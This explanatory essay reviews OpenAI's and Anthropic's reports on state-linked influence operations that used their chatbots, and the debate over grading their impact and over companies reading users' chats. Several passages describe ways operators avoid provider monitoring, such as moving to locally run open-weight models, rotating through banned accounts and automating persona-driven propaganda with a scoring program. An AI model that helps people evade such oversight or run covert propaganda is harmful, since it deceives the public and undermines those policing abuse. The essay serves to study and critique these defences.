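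Sneer Review posted mainly on TikTok and X. Its two TikTok videos had 25,000 likes between them, and posts by its main X account typically got about 10,000 views each. These numbers are far larger than any in the May 2024 report. However, the operators had used ChatGPT to write many of the comments under the posts, so OpenAI's *Operation "Sneer Review"* (2025) also treated the likes and views with caution. OpenAI said it would lower the operation's grade if more evidence emerged that most of them were fake.

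Russian users promoted the website of the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as a community of experts based in Israel, and a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. Most of their posts got few views, but their Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT to write posts for one of these channels. For the others, they used it mainly to make logos and summaries. The channels' following is therefore weak evidence that AI-written text attracts readers.

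Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines, the two cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (2026), went well beyond social media. The Russians behind Dark Clark secretly ran a research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently didn't know who they worked for. The operators claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported one event, and a Polish outlet then picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for Bandera's supporters, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

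A politician's reaction fits Category 5, and a school event held because of a forged email might count as the "concrete action" of Category 6. The lower grade seems sensible, though, because the claim that the operators caused the event comes from their own reports to their superiors, and OpenAI found that they had taken credit for things they had nothing to do with.

Dark Clark is also poor evidence that AI helps propaganda spread. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write those internal reports. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes some fakes they also made with it, including forged leaks and scripts for audio recordings. At least some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials, but in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to create campaign material.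 Dark Clark's grade describes an operation that used ChatGPT, whereas Doppelganger's grade in May 2024 described only the activity linked to the models, so the 2 and the 5 are hard to compare. OpenAI has also become better at finding complex operations, which could explain part of the rise.

Bogus Bylines challenges the 2024 finding more strongly because AI helped produce the material that spread. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write pitches to editors under seven invented names. OpenAI found almost 100 of their articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The Middle East Monitor, a British site, ran at least 21. Another persona posted on Daily Kos, an American site, but only in its community section, where anyone can post without review.

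Darren Linvill of Clemson University, one of Wack's co-authors, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to do this a few years earlier. This is an expert's judgement, not a measured comparison, but it is plausible because an editor is more likely than a casual Telegram reader to reject clumsy English. The articles often drew few comments or reactions, so it is unclear how many people read them.

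The same operators used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which got little response. OpenAI graded these comments 2 and the articles 4, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Both were written with AI help, so the difference probably came from the editors who accepted the articles and gave them an existing readership. OpenAI argued in May 2024 that content needs a distribution system to reach anyone, and it has since seen the same pattern across the 30 operations it has exposed. The five operations in its first report relied mostly on fake accounts and their own websites, so their low grades don't show what the same models could do for operators who can get editors to publish their work.

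## The dispute over AI companies policing influence operations

Most critics of OpenAI's May 2024 report questioned whether the public can trust a company to investigate its own users, and how much such investigations achieve. They did not object to the bans.

### The case for the practice

An AI company can see propaganda before anyone posts it, cut off the people who asked for it, and warn the platforms where they plan to publish. Outsiders often can't tell that a post came from a model. Naushad UzZaman, co-founder of the software company Blackbird.AI, said in Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* that reliable detectors for AI text don't exist and probably never will. OpenAI has less need for a detector because it can match posts to its own records.

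Operators also give chatbots information they would never publish. In one of the Chinese campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June 2026, operators had ChatGPT edit work reports, including one on how to build up Facebook accounts and hide their coordination from Facebook. According to NPR, Dark Clark's internal reports contained information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

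The company's records can also connect activity that looks unrelated. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes about 70 news websites aimed at readers in the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The sites looked independent, but Anthropic traced them all to a single operator's account.

### Whether outsiders can check the claims

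Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Renée DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, responded to OpenAI's report in an MIT Technology Review op-ed, *Propagandists are using AI too* (2024). They praised OpenAI for putting its assessment of impact first, since exaggerated accounts of propaganda can themselves weaken trust in elections. But they didn't think people should just take a powerful company's word for its findings, and they asked OpenAI to share more data with researchers, as Twitter and Meta had done. Twitter regularly released sets of posts from state-linked accounts before Elon Musk bought the company, and Meta had set up an archive of removed content for researchers.

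OpenAI has since published more of its evidence. Its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes how a user with links to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, used a single prompt to generate seven tweets. OpenAI found six of them on X. One, posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers, got over 150,000 views, while another, posted by an account with 827 followers, got 57. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI, and readers can judge that reasoning for themselves. OpenAI's investigators also discussed its June 2026 report in a public livestream.

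Neither of those 2026 reports included a dataset of prompts and outputs. Anthropic went somewhat further that September by publishing a sample of the 70 fake news sites with their X accounts and saying the full list was available separately. OpenAI could likewise give researchers an archive of the posts it has already matched.

Outsiders can sometimes check the public parts of a case. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reported that researchers said the International Burke Institute had falsely claimed them as affiliates. UNICEF also denied being a partner, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. The institute disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings but did not address UNICEF's denial. This supports OpenAI's view that the institute was not what it seemed,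 but doesn't show whether it was linked to Russian ChatGPT users.

### A company policing its own product

Justin Sherman, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, said in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* that no developer could remove all the risk from its technology and that OpenAI was right to act. But he found it "amusing" that the company and its chief executive professed such concern about elections while they kept rapidly building the technology that made the harm possible.

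Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made a harsher version of this criticism after OpenAI's June 2025 report. In Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*, she argued that such reports cast OpenAI as the good guy and distract from its responsibility for the tool. She also noted that OpenAI had refused to watermark its text with a hidden pattern that software can recognise. Watermarks would give outsiders some of the detection ability that OpenAI now has almost to itself, although rewriting or translating the text can remove them.

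OpenAI did not fully enforce its rules in its own GPT Store. BOOM's *Meta, OpenAI Combat Manipulated Content Targeting Indian Elections, Sikh Groups* reported that at least eight chatbots there, all made for the 2024 Indian elections, clearly broke the company's rules on campaigning.

Social media companies have the same conflict of interest, and few people conclude that they should stop removing fake accounts. The conflict matters more when OpenAI assesses its own product. Its finding that its models had not meaningfully increased any operation's reach was good news for OpenAI, and it rests largely on the company's own judgement.

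### What one company cannot see

Goldstein warned GZERO Media that people "should not over-index" on a single report, because nobody knew which operations OpenAI had missed. Some of those operations may use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they are used.

The researcher Lukasz Olejnik thinks the most serious influence operations will use models they run themselves. In *AI propaganda factories*, published in his newsletter TechLetters in 2025, he described testing such models on ordinary hardware. When told to write as personas with a set ideology, age or tone, the models stayed in character, and in back-and-forth threads they expressed the assigned ideology even more strongly. A second program could score the drafts and post the best ones with no human involved. Olejnik argued that models like ChatGPT are poorly suited to long campaigns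 because the provider can detect, slow or shut down the user. He therefore expected threat reports to miss the important activity.

OpenAI's February 2026 report includes a case that partly supports him. The company had banned an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 this user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The plan included complaints from fake foreign residents and accusations of far-right sympathies. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which the operators had launched without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI then found matching hashtags and memes on several platforms, mostly with no engagement.

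The user had also asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a much larger effort, called "cyber special operations". These described 300 operators in one province and similar teams in others, thousands of fake accounts, and experiments with locally run Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. One described a site whose name matched the logo on revealscum[.]com, the website from OpenAI's first report. Another described faking a dissident's death with an obituary and photos of a gravestone. Voice of America had reported a hoax matching this description in 2023.

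OpenAI wrote that it could not "prove or disprove all the user's claims". Checking some would require evidence that only social media platforms hold, and others concerned offline events, such as officers posing as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident. The user may also have exaggerated, as people do when reporting on their own work. Still, the user admitted in one report that of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 had received over 300 shares or comments.

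OpenAI had seen one account belonging to an effort with at least hundreds of staff. The campaign against Takaichi went ahead despite OpenAI's refusal, and the company found out only because the user asked for help with the paperwork. If the user had given the paperwork to a local model as well, OpenAI would probably have seen nothing more.

The case doesn't show that bans push operators towards open-weight models. The user returned to ChatGPT after a refusal, and the teams were already trying local models for other reasons. The Chinese operators in the June 2026 report also chose ChatGPT, and OpenAI said it could not tell why. Other banned users open new accounts. Anthropic found one man in Bangladesh who had rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake news. Olejnik was probably right that threat reports miss a lot, but he was too confident that serious operators would avoid the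 big commercial models.

### Whom to name, and when

OpenAI published its first report two days before the final phase of India's 2024 election, as Firstpost's *'Very dangerous threat'* noted. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a minister of state in the BJP government, complained that OpenAI could have released its findings "much earlier". OpenAI had detected STOIC's Indian activity in May, when four of the seven phases of voting took place, according to Business Standard's *BJP slams OpenAI for late report on dangerous threat*.

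OpenAI's best defence is that it had stopped some of this activity within 24 hours. An announcement during the voting would have told millions of people about a campaign that hardly anyone had seen. It could also have added to accusations between the parties. Chandrasekhar claimed that such operations were run "by and/or on behalf of some Indian political parties", although the press later reported that STOIC's client was an Israeli ministry. His complaint is stronger as an objection to the process, because a private American company decided alone when Indian voters would learn of foreign interference in their election. A published rule, such as a deadline for telling election officials, would partly address this objection.

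OpenAI's choice of subject drew sharper criticism in June 2026, when it reported on a Chinese campaign against American data centres. *'Clearly, people hate data centers'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) described how the company needs data centres and was expanding Stargate, its own data-centre project. The subject was already political. Days before OpenAI's report, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) had reported that industry groups blamed China for the opposition, while critics accused them of using China as a bogeyman.

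According to OpenAI, the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They posed as Americans on X and shared comments and comic strips about rising electricity prices, along with links to real news stories. A second group criticised US tariffs, and fake accounts connected to it spread a false story that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. Neither campaign got much engagement. "The debate existed already," Nimmo told reporters, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026).

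Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive* called the findings a convenient narrative for AI developers facing local opposition. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* predicted that politicians would use such reports to blame foreigners whatever the reports concluded. On the day of publication, John Moolenaar, chairman of the US House committee on China, cited the findings as evidence that the Chinese Communist Party exploits American openness. He also accepted in the committee's statement (*Moolenaar*, 2026) that Americans had legitimate questions about data centres.

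OpenAI's factual claims were modest, and independent evidence is consistent with them. Linvill's team at Clemson had looked for a coordinated Chinese effort against data centres, and he said "we haven't found much", according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). OpenAI's conflict of interest is more visible in what it chose to emphasise. It devoted a whole report to two campaigns with almost no audience, and described AI infrastructure as "a foundation of US technological leadership". Both groups of users had also harassed Chinese dissidents, which may have done more harm, but the report's title mentions only the AI debates.

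### Reading users' chats

To catch these operators, a company has to examine what people type into its chatbot. Bender objected that threat reports make large-scale surveillance by an unaccountable company seem normal. She argued that OpenAI does something like a government's intelligence work without needing a warrant. The chats also contain information about people who never agreed to use the service, and many users don't realise they are creating a lasting record.

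The February 2026 report shows how much this access can reveal. Some workers in a Cambodian romance scam gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice, and OpenAI used this as evidence. The same access lets OpenAI read honest users' tax questions, even if few readers will object to its use against scammers.

A company has to look at some users' activity to enforce rules against hidden coordination, so the practical question is how much it looks at and who checks. OpenAI's February and June 2026 reports don't give the number of innocent users whose chats investigators read. An independent auditor could examine that without making anyone's chats public.

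Bender also criticised the reports for casting China as the enemy. That criticism applies more to the June 2026 report, in which OpenAI wrote of "democratic AI", than to the May 2024 one, in which it also exposed an Israeli company.

### More AI companies report as other monitors cut back

OpenAI has published about ten threat reports since February 2024, which now cover scams as well as propaganda and hacking. Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025. An early one described an "influence-as-a-service" operation, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025). CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* noted that Google's February 2026 reporting, like OpenAI's, mostly showed attackers using AI in limited ways to boost existing operations.

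Anthropic's September 2026 report adopted Nimmo's Breakout Scale, which should make the two companies' cases easier to compare, but the report's grades don't always seem to match his definitions. Anthropic put a Turkish company's platform for manipulating Malaysian politics, with about a thousand fake accounts, in Category 2 because it saw no breakout to real communities. It put the Bangladeshi fake-news operation in Category 3, but by Nimmo's definitions that operation looks more like a Category 2, because Anthropic found no evidence that the content had reached anyone beyond the channels that posted it.

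Several other monitors have cut back over the same period. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow how posts spread. Meta's public list of its threat reports (2024) has no entries after December 2024, although the company may have stopped updating the page. The US State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 after Congress failed to renew it. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and that August the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced plans to scale back the Foreign Malign Influence Center.

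These cuts affect AI companies too. In May 2024 OpenAI relied on Meta and the FBI to say who was behind Spamouflage. With fewer such investigators, an AI company that finds a new network is more likely to have only its own records as evidence.
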